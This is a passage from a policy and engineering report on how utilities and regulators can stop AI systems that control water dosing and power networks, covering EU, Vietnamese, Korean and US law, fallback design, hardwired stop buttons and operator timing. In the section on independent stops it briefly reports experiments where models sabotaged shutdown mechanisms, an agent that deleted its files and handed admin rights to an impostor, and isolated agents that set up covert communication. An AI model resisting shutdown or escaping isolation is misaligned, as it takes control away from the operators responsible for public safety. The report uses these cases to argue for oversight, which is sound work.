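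The utility judges for itself whether it has reason to suspend the AI, and much of what it knows about the AI comes from the provider. An operator who sees only the AI's own summary may never find a reason to suspend it. The article is of little use to a utility that lacks independent measurements, and it does not require the utility to obtain them. Perez regards it as a general weakness of AI law that the regulated company often decides whether the threshold for intervening has been crossed.

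Article 20 also requires the provider to act immediately if it has reason to consider that its system breaches the Act, and the provider may have to withdraw, disable or recall the system. A vendor with remote access could therefore have a legal reason to switch off a doser during a night shift. The provider must inform its customers, but the article doesn't set a notice period. The fallback therefore has to work when someone outside the plant stops the system, as well as when the operator does.

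### The EU: what the authorities can do, and when

In the EU, market surveillance authorities have powers over an AI system as a product, but no public authority can press the stop button or order anyone to press it. Under Article 79, if an AI system presents a risk and does not comply with the Act, the authority must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of at most 15 working days. If the company fails to do so, the authority must itself restrict or remove the system. Under Article 82, if a high-risk system complies with the Act but is still dangerous, the authority must require "all appropriate measures" to remove the risk.

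These powers cover an AI that is already running only because the Act defines "recall" to include taking a system out of service or disabling its use. The timetable of fifteen working days also suits products better than plants, since water at the invented works passes through the contact tank in a nominal hour. An authority can have a defective doser removed from other waterworks, which matters if a vendor has sold the same model to twenty of them, but it cannot act in time to help the shift that discovers the fault.

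Most of these requirements do not apply yet. The duties for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, including those in Articles 14, 20 and 26, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) identifies Regulation 2026/1744 as the act that changed the timetable. The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late.

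The authorities' powers are in a different part of the Act, and Perez says Article 82 applies from 2 August 2026. These powers will probably have little effect on utilities before December 2027. Authorities can use Article 79 only when a system breaches the Act, and Article 82 only when a high-risk system complies with it. Until the high-risk requirements apply, almost none of the Act's rules cover a dosing AI.

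Article 111 also exempts systems that are on the market or in service before the duties start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design is unchanged, which could affect a municipal waterworks, depending on its legal form. A private utility that installs a doser in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could run it for years without the stop that the Act would require for one installed a month later.

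This cut-off gives vendors a reason to sell early and to avoid redesigns, including some that would make a system safer. There is a case for it, since forcing every utility to rebuild working controls by a fixed date would carry its own risks. But a utility that signs a contract in 2026 or 2027 can still make everything in Article 14(4)(e) a condition of purchase, and adding a stop is much easier before installation than afterwards.

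### Vietnam: a stop after a serious incident

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence has been in force since 1 March 2026. When a serious incident occurs, Article 12 requires developers and providers to promptly apply technical measures to rectify, temporarily suspend or recall the system, and to notify the authorities. The competent state agency can also require a temporary suspension, recall or reassessment "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail first. Perez thinks this law assigns stopping duties more completely than any other national law in the survey.

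A utility that runs a plant in Vietnam is normally a deployer, and Article 12 requires deployers only to record and report the incident and to help put it right. The duty to suspend the AI falls on the developer and the provider, who may be in another city and may have no connection to the plant's controls. The article does not forbid the utility to stop the AI first, and it would make no sense to wait. But the utility has to create that authority in its own operating rules, because Article 12 does not assign it.

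Vietnam's Article 12 also applies only after a serious incident, whereas the EU's Article 26(5) applies as soon as the deployer has reason to see a risk. For older systems, Vietnam temporarily allows the state to act before an incident. AI that was running before March 2026 has 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that period, Article 35 lets the authority have a system suspended or terminated if it determines that the system poses a risk of serious harm. For energy and water utilities, the period ends in March 2027.

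### The United States: guidance, failed bills and a pending one

The United States has no federal law on stopping an AI that runs a utility. NIST's voluntary risk management framework calls for mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate AI systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use, and for clear responsibility for using those mechanisms. Sheh and Stanley's concept note outlines a profile that would apply the framework to critical-infrastructure sectors such as energy and water. The profile is still at the planning stage and would also be voluntary.

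State law adds little. California's SB 833 would have required state agencies in charge of critical infrastructure to have a person monitor an AI in real time and approve each action before it took effect. That would have ruled out closed-loop control of a doser. The state Senate passed the bill in 2025, but it stalled in the Assembly and did not become law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover advanced AI models, require developers to report critical safety incidents but give no one the authority to interrupt a model.

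Montana's Right to Compute Act, which became law in 2025, addresses critical infrastructure controlled by AI. The final text appears to require only that the deployer develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework such as NIST's. An earlier version of the bill also required the ability to disable the AI and return to human control, so summaries based on that version can mislead. A careful policy would still include a way to stop the AI, because NIST's framework does, but the Act does not appear to require one directly.

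The proposal closest to a public power to order a stop is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover a company that offers others an AI whose development took more than $100 million of computing and that earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous year.

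A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from producing outputs, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the technology down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order proportionate action after a "covered incident". Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and loss of control, which can mean that the AI disobeys its developer or operator in a critical-infrastructure setting. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

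Hardly any utility would meet the revenue test, and a typical dosing model costs far less than $100 million to develop. The bill would instead affect utilities as customers, if they used a control-room assistant or software agent that runs on a covered model. It takes some account of such customers by requiring the Secretary, when writing the general rules, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the option of moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

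The clause on emergency orders does not repeat those considerations, but it does require proportionate action and consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The AI company must notify users only after it receives the order, and then only "to the extent practicable". A control room might therefore learn of the order when its AI assistant stops responding. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would at least have required the developer to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

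Something similar has already happened without a dedicated law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not restore full access until 1 July. Perez's account cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Lieu argues that the episode shows why thresholds and graduated options should exist before an emergency, since officials had no option between doing nothing and causing a worldwide shutdown. Whether or not the bill passes, a utility's AI that depends on a remote model can become unavailable within hours and remain so for weeks, for reasons unrelated to the plant.

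### Seven of forty instruments

Perez's survey gives an idea of how unusual binding rules on stopping are. It covers forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding stop requirement:

- the EU AI Act
- Korea's AI Basic Act and its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization
- Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence
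- China's 2023 measures on generative AI and its 2026 measures on human-like AI services
- California's AI Transparency Act

A provision counts if it gives someone the power to order an interruption, or requires someone to carry one out or make one possible. The interruption can affect the AI or the service that provides it. Perez leaves out measures against a single user, such as closing an abusive account, because the system keeps running for everyone else. The total includes enacted law that does not yet apply, such as the EU's postponed duties.

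These counting rules raise the result in some ways and lower it in others. Korea's AI Basic Act qualifies only because Perez counts an order to end a violation where obeying it may mean withdrawing the system. But the forty include thirteen state laws on companion chatbots, none with a stop requirement, which Perez's table groups into a single row. Counting by row would give seven of 28, or 25%, instead of 17.5%. At least ten of the others are voluntary standards, pledges or company policies, which could not contain a binding legal duty.

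Of the seven provisions, only the EU Act, Korea's older Framework Act and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop an AI system in operation. The Chinese and Californian rules mostly concern content and online services. None of the seven fully explains how several parties should coordinate a stop or what records they must preserve, and they give utilities almost no guidance on when the system may resume.

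The survey also excludes laws that regulate an existing activity into which companies have introduced AI, such as vehicle codes. That rule leaves out ordinary electricity and drinking-water law. A water regulator may well have the power to close a works or require manual dosing, whatever software the plant uses. Someone may therefore be able to order a utility to stop, even though the figure of seven in forty shows how little AI law deals with stopping.

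### Are the duties too vague?

Perez complains that the EU's stop rule leaves open who may stop the system and when, what counts as a safe state, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. The complaint applies even more strongly to Korea, where a requirement to have a stop can only be inferred from the AI Basic Act. Suppose an operator at the invented waterworks presses the vendor's button and the AI halts, but the controller keeps holding a dose that is too low. The vendor can argue that its system halted safely, and the utility can reply that the water is not safe. An inspector would find very little in the Act to settle the dispute.

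General wording can be justified because these laws cover very different systems. Korea's list of high-impact fields runs from energy and drinking water to loan assessments and the grading of schoolchildren (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, CSET translation, 2025). An AI that assesses loans can stop while applicants wait. An AI that controls dosing at a water plant has to hand control to something else, and one halfway through switching a district between power lines may have to finish the step before it stops. A single statutory rule, such as a halt within ten seconds, would suit the loan system but could cause a blackout on the power network.

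*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the US technology-policy think tank ITIF, takes this argument further and proposes replacing the self-assessments and documentation in Articles 33 to 35 with measurable outcomes that each ministry sets for its own sector. For a dosing AI, a ministry could require that the chlorine residual stay above a limit throughout a handover to manual control. That would be much easier to test than "human management and supervision". Korean law already leaves some room for sector rules, since Article 34(3) treats an operator as compliant if it has taken equivalent measures under certain other laws.

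A law that leaves its details to others works only if someone writes them. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that a statute can create a duty but leave its operation to later rules, while voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail but carries no penalty for ignoring it. The EU postponed its stop duty by 16 months while the standards were unfinished. Perez adds that aviation, rail and petrochemical regulators also depend on what companies tell them, but have built institutions for questioning it, such as mandatory reporting and independent investigators in aviation. AI law so far has no comparable institutions. Water and energy regulators may be better placed to question companies, because many already inspect plants and know what a safe chlorine residual or a secure grid looks like.

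Some vagueness helps operators. Article 26(5) requires only a "reason to consider" that there may be a risk, so a utility can suspend an AI on a suspicion. A precise threshold, such as a residual below 0.5 mg/L, would be easier to enforce, but operators might come to think they should not act until it is reached. It would be better to require suspension at the threshold and leave operators free to suspend the AI earlier.

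The engineering detail therefore belongs with standards and sector regulators, who can set different limits for a waterworks and a substation. Leaving them to decide who may order a stop is harder to justify. Every sector needs a way to stop the AI that is in place before it goes into service, a person on shift who may use it without asking permission, and a named public body that can order its use in an emergency. A law can state each of these in about a sentence, and none depends on technical details such as chlorine chemistry or grid frequency. The EU will require a means of stopping the AI from December 2027, and Korea has an emergency power but has not settled which agency would use it. None of the laws in the table states plainly that the operator on shift may act without permission, so a utility has to write that into its own rules.

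## Designing the stop and the fallback

An operator allowed to stop an AI will still hesitate if nobody knows how the plant will run without it. The fallback is therefore designed first, and the stop control second. Missing equipment seems to be a common obstacle. Perez used two language models to code some 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80% of those, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the cases of informational and economic harm mostly lacked a legal power to intervene, while the cases of physical harm mostly lacked the technical means. The physical cases Perez mentions involve vehicles and robots, so they are only a rough guide to utilities.

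### Choosing the fallback

The simplest fallback is to hold the last value the AI sent. This needs almost no extra equipment, and it works for a few minutes if the AI has only lost its connection. It is dangerous if the last value was wrong, or if the plant is filling or emptying something. Suppose a town's storage tank is half full, with 1,500 cubic metres in it, and the town draws 0.2 cubic metres a second. If the AI that schedules the pumps fails while they are off, and the fallback keeps them off, the tank empties in about two hours. If it fails while they are delivering 0.35 cubic metres a second, and the fallback keeps them running, the tank overflows in just under three hours.

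Power networks usually allow less time. When the AI that dispatches generators fails, local governors keep adjusting each machine's output to correct small mismatches between supply and demand. But if demand climbs by 20 megawatts a minute on a winter morning and the generators have 300 megawatts in reserve, the reserve will run out in 15 minutes. In voltage control, a held value may no longer be right later in the day. Capacitor banks, which raise the voltage, help during the evening peak but can push it too high overnight if they stay connected.

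Returning to a fixed setpoint avoids holding a bad last value, and engineers can check the setpoint in advance. For chlorine, they need to fix the dose and let the pump speed follow the flow. If they instead fix the pump to deliver 0.75 grams a second and the flow through the hypothetical works halves, the dose doubles to 3 mg/L. A fixed daily timetable can run water pumps on an ordinary day, but it will not respond to a burst main. Fixed outputs are a poor fallback for generators because their total output would match demand only by chance.

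A conventional controller responds to measurements, so it can usually run the plant for much longer. Level switches can start and stop pumps, automatic regulators can correct local voltage, and an older dispatch program can rank generators by cost while keeping the lines within their limits. The utility usually loses some efficiency, for instance by running pumps when electricity is expensive. Voltage regulators that the AI previously coordinated may also work against each other, unless engineers have given them different delays.

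A shared sensor is the more serious danger. The IEC (2003), the international standards body for electrical equipment, warns in its guidance that one faulty sensor can make a controller act wrongly and also prevent the safety trip from detecting the problem. This can happen when a dosing AI and its shut-off share a chlorine analyser. If an operator suspends the AI because the analyser has drifted, a conventional fallback controller that uses the same analyser will repeat the AI's mistake.

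Manual operation works best for unforeseen events, but it is slow and takes up staff time. One person can easily run a few pumps that feed a large tank, or phone instructions to five power stations, but cannot phone 500 small generators or correct a voltage dip that lasts a second. Sharma and Pursiainen also point out that stress and information overload worsen people's decisions in a crisis, which is when a utility is most likely to need manual operation.

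Shutting the process down is safe only if the service has storage or another source of supply. A waterworks with a full reservoir can shut down for a few hours, but switching off generators because their scheduler has failed could cause a blackout.

| Service | First fallback | If that fails | Choice to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine dosing | Fixed dose, with pump speed following the flow | Manual pump setting and hand-tested samples, then a sequenced shutdown | Stopping the chlorine while water still flows |
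| Pump scheduling | Level switches in the tank | Manual starts and stops | Holding the last on or off state for hours |
| Generator dispatch | Conventional dispatch program, starting from the last schedule that operators checked | Direct instructions to the largest generators | Shutting down generators that the system needs |
| Voltage control | Local automatic regulators | Preset positions for the time of day | Disconnecting voltage support under heavy load |

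A fallback must also keep working without anything the stop switches off. Perez describes a crude oil train parked overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. The engineer had applied too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes that needed a running locomotive. After a fire in the lead locomotive, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. A utility could make a similar mistake if the AI's server also calculates the flow rate for the dosing controller or runs the low-chlorine alarm. Before choosing a fallback, engineers should list everything else that runs on the AI's hardware.

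### A stop that does not depend on the AI

The stop should act on the equipment that receives the AI's commands, because asking the AI to stop itself is less reliable. Perez explains that in agents built on language models, the model only produces a request, which ordinary software carries out. Revoking that software's credentials or cutting its connection therefore works whatever the model produces. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

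Those tests used artificial situations, and a model that only calculates a chlorine dose has no obvious way to resist being stopped. It can still crash or freeze, though, and a frozen program won't respond to a request to stop. Blocking the model's commands at the equipment that receives them works whether the model resists or freezes.

IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the second edition of the standard IEC 61511-1, already covers manual shutdown in process plants. It applies to safety instrumented systems, the separate equipment that brings a plant to a safe state. Unless the plant's safety specification provides otherwise, the standard requires a manual means, such as an emergency push button, of operating the final valves or switches independently of the logic solver, the computer that runs the safety logic. IEC's guidance on the first edition describes manual means that are also independent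 of the ordinary control system. The button may go through the logic solver if the shutdown has to follow a sequence and the team that analysed the hazards agrees.

A waterworks without a safety instrumented system can copy the principle. Its operators need a physical switch that still works when the AI, the office network and the control-room screens are down. A stop icon on the vendor's dashboard may be a useful extra, but it does not meet this need. IEC also expects designers to allow for failures of the operator's screens, and suggests planning an orderly shutdown in case every display fails.

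Separation also protects against attack, because an attacker who reaches a plant's network cannot reprogram a simple switch and a pair of wires. In 2017, as Perez describes, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, that could reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

The controller also needs a rule for when the AI's signal disappears. In 1898, Britain's Metropolitan Railway required a train driver who ran over a warning detonator and then saw no further signal to treat the absence as a danger signal. A dosing controller that should receive a new value every minute can likewise switch to the fallback after three misses. Each value should include proof that it was newly calculated, because a communications program can keep sending an old value long after the model has frozen.

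Perez notes that process plants commonly use wiring that drives the process to its safe state when power fails, although the IEC standard does not require it. If a waterworks wired its chlorine pump this way, a broken cable would stop disinfection. The same wiring works well for the AI's permission to send commands, because a broken cable then blocks the AI's commands and leaves the pump running. For safety equipment that does not go to a safe state when it loses power, IEC requires a power-loss alarm, and its 2003 guidance suggests considering a local manual control.

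### Old commands, sudden jumps and overrides that last

Commands that an AI has already sent can remain in force after someone stops it. A dispatch AI may have given each generator a list of targets for the next six hours, and deleting the list at the control centre does not remove the copies at the power stations. Each command should therefore carry an expiry time and a session number. When someone stops the AI, the receiving controllers close that session and reject all commands that belong to it. An AI that switches power lines may need an exception so that it can finish a step already under way.

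Engineers call a handover without a sudden change in output "bumpless". The standby controller copies the current output while it is idle, so it takes over at that level and then moves gradually to its own target. Without this tracking, a conventional controller can add up errors for hours while it has no influence on the plant, then swing the output sharply when it takes over. Lowering a generator's output by 40 megawatts over ten minutes changes it by 4 megawatts a minute, which other generators can follow more easily than a single step.

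A smooth transfer can also prolong a fault, because it starts from the AI's last value. A sensible rule is to start from that value if it is within limits engineers set beforehand, and otherwise to go straight to the fixed setpoint. Chlorine dosing needs less care in the transfer, because a quick change in dose does not damage the pump or the tank.

Once someone has stopped the AI, it should stay stopped. The IEC requires that a safety system that has put a process in a safe state must keep it there until someone initiates a reset, unless the safety specification provides otherwise. According to the 2003 guidance, a restart should normally require manual action by the operator. A repaired network connection or a rebooted server must therefore not restore the AI's control. The AI's account should not have permission to change the selector switch, the alarm limits or the reset.

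The AI should be easy to stop and harder to restart. Perez cites a case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. A stop button inside a locked control room needs no password because the door already restricts who can reach it. Stop commands sent from outside and all resets need a verified sender.

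### Limits on what the AI may command

Fixed limits work even if nobody notices that something is wrong. The local controller checks each command and refuses any that is too high, too low, too soon after the last one or too different from it. It should also alert an operator when the AI keeps reaching a limit, because either the AI is faulty or the plant is in a condition nobody planned for.

Limits on single commands can miss dangerous combinations. The first edition of the process-safety standard (IEC, 2003) requires designers to identify combinations of outputs that the safety system must avoid. For example, a network AI may safely open either of the two breakers that feed a hospital, but never both. The check for such combinations has to run where every relevant command is received, which may be a substation controller or the control centre.

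The AI must not be able to edit its own limits. Sharma and Pursiainen refer to a 2024 ISO technical report that discusses putting non-AI safety functions around equipment that an AI controls. IEC prohibits AI in a programmable logic solver if a company chooses the device for the second of four safety levels because of its good record in earlier use. This rule is narrower than a ban on AI in process safety, but it suggests keeping the limit checker simple.

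Narrow limits can stop the AI from responding correctly to unusual water conditions or demand, while wide ones let more bad commands through. CISA suggests utilities can move from fixed thresholds to anomaly detection as their processes mature. An anomaly detector may catch a dose that is within the limits but unusual for the conditions. It can also fail in ways that are hard to predict, so it seems wise to keep the fixed limits as a backup.

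### Stop categories and sequenced shutdown

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Category 0 removes power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power, while category 2 does the same but leaves the power on.

Applied directly to a chlorine pump, these categories would mislead, because stopping the pump is usually the wrong response. They are more useful for describing how the AI loses control of the plant:

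- **Category 0:** The controller rejects the AI's commands at once. This suits a doser, since the fixed dose can take over immediately.
- **Category 1:** The AI or the controller completes a defined step, and then the AI loses access. This suits the switching of power lines. It needs a time limit, after which access ends even if the step is incomplete.
- **Category 2:** The AI loses the ability to change anything but keeps receiving data. Its outputs then go into a log, as in shadow mode, and can help engineers to work out what went wrong.

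A utility may want more than one type of stop for the same system. Perez gives the example of escalators, which have a gentle "glide stop" for ordinary halts and an immediate stop for emergencies. If a utility has both, the buttons should look different and their labels should describe what each does to the plant.

When the whole process has to stop, the order of the steps matters. Perez describes how a chemical plant contains heat, pressure and reactive material, so cutting power abruptly can cause the release the operator was trying to prevent. Engineers design the shutdown sequence in advance and back it up with layers of protection, from operators responding to alarms, through automatic shutdown, to relief valves and physical containment. US workplace rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators".

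Shutting down a waterworks in the wrong order can do harm. If the operator stops the chlorine first, undosed water flows into the contact tank. If the chlorine pump keeps running after the inflow has stopped, concentrated chlorine collects around the injection point. The inflow should therefore fall gradually while the chlorine pump slows in proportion, so that both reach zero together.

Someone also has to recognise when to start the sequence. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms warned of high pressure, but staff attributed it to a familiar condensate problem. The chemical release killed four workers. An alarm for a utility's AI should therefore specify the required action, such as "switch doser to fixed dose". If safety depends on an operator responding to an alarm, IEC's guidance treats both the alarm and the shutdown switch as part of the safety function, so they need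 the same care as the automatic parts.

### What CISA asks for

CISA's December 2025 guidance addresses many of the same issues for AI in operational technology, though more generally. It is voluntary and starts from the position that "humans are responsible for functional safety". It calls for a fallback for every process that uses AI, and it urges caution about unattended control, partly because an AI may respond too slowly for the equipment.

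Adding an AI creates new ways for the plant to fail, so CISA asks operators to include these failures in their existing safety and incident-response plans, along with how to bypass or replace the AI. It also recommends defining a known good state, so that staff can tell when they need to restore a system from backup. Staff should practise checking the AI against other evidence, such as separate sensors, voltage readings or what they can see and hear.

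CISA leaves the harder design decisions to the utility. Its guidance contains no response times and does not specify who on shift may stop the AI. It calls for failsafes but does not require a manual control that is independent of the AI and its network, so a utility could follow all of the advice and still have a stop button that depends on the network it is supposed to disconnect. The IEC provisions are more useful on this point. CISA also leaves each sector to define its own safe states, which is reasonable in a document that covers both dams and power grids.

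### Several agents, or a vendor's remote service

Stopping one of several AI agents may leave another able to cause the same harm. Suppose a second AI at the invented works controls the inflow, and raises it from 0.5 to 0.7 cubic metres a second just after an operator has suspended the doser. The fixed dose stays correct because the chlorine pump follows the flow, but the nominal contact time falls from 60 minutes to about 43. With a residual of 1.0 mg/L, this reduces CT from 60 to about 43 mg·min/L.

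A utility should therefore apply the stop to the plant's outputs as well as to the individual agents. Each setpoint should accept commands from one source at a time, and a stop should block every AI from writing to it, including any agent that takes over the suspended agent's tasks. Telling the agents to keep to their own areas is not enough. Perez recounts a test in July 2026 in which OpenAI meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but the agents found a way to communicate and set up a message board.

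A single button that stops every AI on the site helps if staff suspect an attack or cannot tell which agent is at fault. But it puts every fallback into use at once, and the night shift may not have enough people to watch the dose, the pumps and the filters together. The works probably needs both a site-wide stop and stops for individual agents, with the individual stops as the normal choice.

When a vendor runs the AI remotely, the vendor can switch off its model, the cloud company can switch off the server and the utility can block the connection, but it may be that none of them can stop the whole arrangement. The utility should therefore place its stop where commands enter the plant. A stop there also blocks a vendor's engineer who has logged in separately to maintain the system. CISA recommends recording the AI under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines, which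 helps staff work out afterwards who or what sent a command.

CISA prefers that the plant push data out to the AI and that the AI have no permanent connection back in. This works well for advice but is awkward for closed-loop control, because the new setpoint has to reach the plant. One compromise is a relay computer at the edge of the plant network. The vendor leaves a proposed setpoint there, and the utility's own software collects it, checks it against the limits and passes it on. The utility can then cut the vendor off completely by shutting down the relay computer.

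The contract should cover the same points. CISA advises utilities to ask whether a product can run on site or without constant internet access, to specify when its AI features can be disabled, and to keep that control with the operator. It also wants vendors to warn customers if they find signs that the AI could give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The utility should also ask whether the fallback needs a licence check on the vendor's server, because it would then fail if the server could not be reached.

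### Who may stop the AI

Giving more people the authority to stop the system lets whoever first sees the danger act on it, but it also allows more needless stops. Reserving the decision for people who understand the consequences reduces needless stops but delays necessary ones.

Some evidence supports the worry about needless stops. The British train operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Railways have responded partly through the design of the alarms. On current carriages, an alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver, who decides where to stop, because stopping in a tunnel can be worse than continuing to the next platform.

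Unlike train passengers, however, control-room staff are trained, and trained people often seem to stop too rarely. Perez cites an aviation study which found that pilots abandon the landing in only about 3% of unstable approaches, although they have the authority to do so and the rules require it. Giving operators the authority to stop an AI may therefore not be enough. They also need to know that managers will not punish a stop made in good faith, even if the AI turns out to have been right.

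The balance between needless and delayed stops depends on what the stop does. Suppose an operator at the invented works suspends an AI that is working properly for an eight-hour night. If the fixed fallback dose is 0.1 mg/L higher than the AI would have chosen, the works uses an extra 1.44 kilograms of chlorine. If the AI is faulty and the operator spends 20 minutes trying to reach a manager before stopping it, 600 cubic metres of badly dosed water enter the contact tank. When the fallback is safe and uses so little extra chlorine, everyone on shift should be able to use the stop.

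Shutting down the whole works is different, because a mistake could leave the town without water. California's refinery rules, introduced after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, offer a model. Any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a process hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. Neither needs a manager's approval. For the invented works, the allocation could look like this:

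| Action | Who may order it | Who may reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the dosing AI | Anyone on shift, an automatic monitor or the vendor | Shift supervisor, after a review |
| Override the dose | Qualified operator | Qualified operator |
| Suspend every AI on site | Qualified operator; anyone may recommend it | Shift supervisor, one system at a time |
| Shut down the works in sequence | Operator in charge; anyone may recommend it | Operations manager |
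| Change the AI's limits | Process engineer, with a colleague's approval | Process engineer, with a colleague's approval |

In power networks, fewer people may need to hold the authority to suspend some AI systems. Suspending a dispatch AI during the morning rise in demand gives the control room a lot of work at a bad moment, so the decision should probably belong to the operator who will do that work. That operator still needs to be on shift and free to decide alone.

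### The invented doser, worked through

At the invented works, the dosing controller can take its setpoint from the AI, the operator or a stored value of 1.5 mg/L. A selector inside the controller determines which one applies. The AI can read the selector's position but cannot change it.

A red button in the control room and another beside the dosing panel are wired to the controller. While the circuit is complete, the AI has permission to set the dose. Pressing either button, or breaking the wire, removes that permission. The controller then closes the AI's session, discards any scheduled doses and sets the dose to 1.5 mg/L. The pressed button latches, and the supervisor needs a key to release it.

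The stop button always sets the chlorine dose to 1.5 mg/L, because a button that always does the same thing is easier to trust. The engineers could have had the controller keep the AI's last dose when it was higher, since too little chlorine is usually the more urgent danger, but then an operator who pressed the button because of an overdose would see the overdose continue. The engineers deal with unusual water separately.

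In this simplified example, the water normally uses up 0.5 mg/L of chlorine, so a dose of 1.5 mg/L leaves a residual of 1.0. The controller restricts the AI to doses between 1.2 and 2.5 mg/L, and to changes of at most 0.1 mg/L in ten minutes. At the lower limit, the residual is 0.7 mg/L and nominal CT is 42. If a storm raises the water's chlorine use to 0.9 mg/L, a dose of 1.2 leaves a residual of only 0.3. The operator therefore has a storm setting, which raises the lower limit to 1.6 mg/L, leaving a residual of 0.7, and the fallback dose to 2.0 mg/L, leaving 1.1.

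The red buttons depend on the dosing controller, which may be faulty or under attack. The chlorine pump therefore has its own hand switch, which bypasses the controller and runs the pump at a speed set on a dial. At normal flow the setting is 2.7 kilograms an hour. A card beside the dial lists the settings for other flows, such as 1.35 kilograms an hour when the flow halves. The hand switch is the closest equivalent to the independent manual control in IEC 61511.

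Operators also need independent evidence. A second chlorine analyser, which neither the AI nor the controller uses, feeds its own display and alarm, and staff keep a hand test kit beside the panel. After a stop, a lamp lights only when a meter on the chlorine line measures the expected flow. Perez describes how passengers in a smoke-filled train at London's Holland Park station in 2013 pulled the alarm, saw little or no response, and climbed out onto the track. An operator who presses a stop button and sees nothing change may similarly start pulling out cables.

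The button corrects the dose for new water but doesn't affect water already in the tank. If the limits were missing and the AI had dosed at 0.9 mg/L for 20 minutes, 600 cubic metres of water, a third of the tank's volume, would have a residual of about 0.4 mg/L. The procedure beside the button therefore also includes testing the water at the tank outlet and, if the residual is too low, adding chlorine there or closing the outlet.

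Closing the outlet means shutting the works down in sequence and supplying the town from storage. A downstream reservoir of 10,800 cubic metres would last six hours when full if the town used water at the plant's normal rate. At a quarter full, it would last only 90 minutes, and the operator may do better to keep the works running on the hand-set pump. The reservoir level should therefore be on the same panel as the stop button.

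## Working out whether a person can act in time

The red button at the invented waterworks has no effect on water already in the tank, so it protects the town only if the operator presses it early enough. Laws and guidance call for "immediate" intervention but set no time limit. An engineer can work out a limit for each fault by comparing two times.

The time available runs from the AI's wrong action to the point at which nobody can prevent the harm. The time required covers everything that has to happen in between. A sensor or a person has to detect the fault, someone has to work out what it is, decide what to do and do it, and the plant has to respond. The arrangement works if:

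detection + diagnosis + decision + action + plant response + margin ≤ time available

The time the plant takes to respond is easy to forget, because operators may feel they have finished once they have turned the switch. It is also easy to underestimate detection time, because it starts when the AI goes wrong, which may be some time before any alarm sounds.

### How nuclear regulators assess a manual action

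The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), also known as NUREG-1852, sets out a detailed method for this comparison. American rules require nuclear plants to protect duplicate safety equipment so that one fire cannot disable both sets. Some plants relied instead on staff to go out and operate valves or switches by hand, and the method helps the regulator's reviewers judge whether such a plan would work. The document is guidance and concerns fires, but a utility that expects people to take over from an AI faces the same question: whether they can do by hand, in time, what the equipment has stopped doing properly.

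The regulator's clock starts at the first cue, such as an alarm, so anything that happened earlier has already shortened the time available. The assessment then has four steps:

1. Estimate the time available, allowing for fires that spread quickly and detectors that respond slowly.
2. Estimate how long people need to diagnose the problem and act, and confirm the estimate with a timed demonstration. This includes fetching procedures and tools, walking to the equipment and checking that the action worked.
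3. Compare the two times.
4. Add time for whatever the demonstration could not reproduce.

The first three steps show whether an action is feasible, meaning that people can do it in time. The fourth helps show whether it is reliable, meaning that different crews can do it under varying conditions with a high success rate. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible, but not that it is reliable.

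Demonstrations tend to underestimate how long people would take to act in an emergency. If the plant is running, staff may only be able to mime turning a valve. In a real emergency, a door may be locked, a handwheel stiff or a radio faulty, and the person needed may be on the far side of the site. Staff also differ in strength, memory and how they react to pressure.

In 2004 an expert panel estimated how much extra time would cover the differences between a demonstration and a real event. Its results suggested doubling the demonstrated time, so a job that takes 20 minutes in a demonstration would need 40 minutes available. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission presents this factor of two as an illustration and says that analysts need not always use it, but it is a reasonable starting point for a utility with no data of its own.

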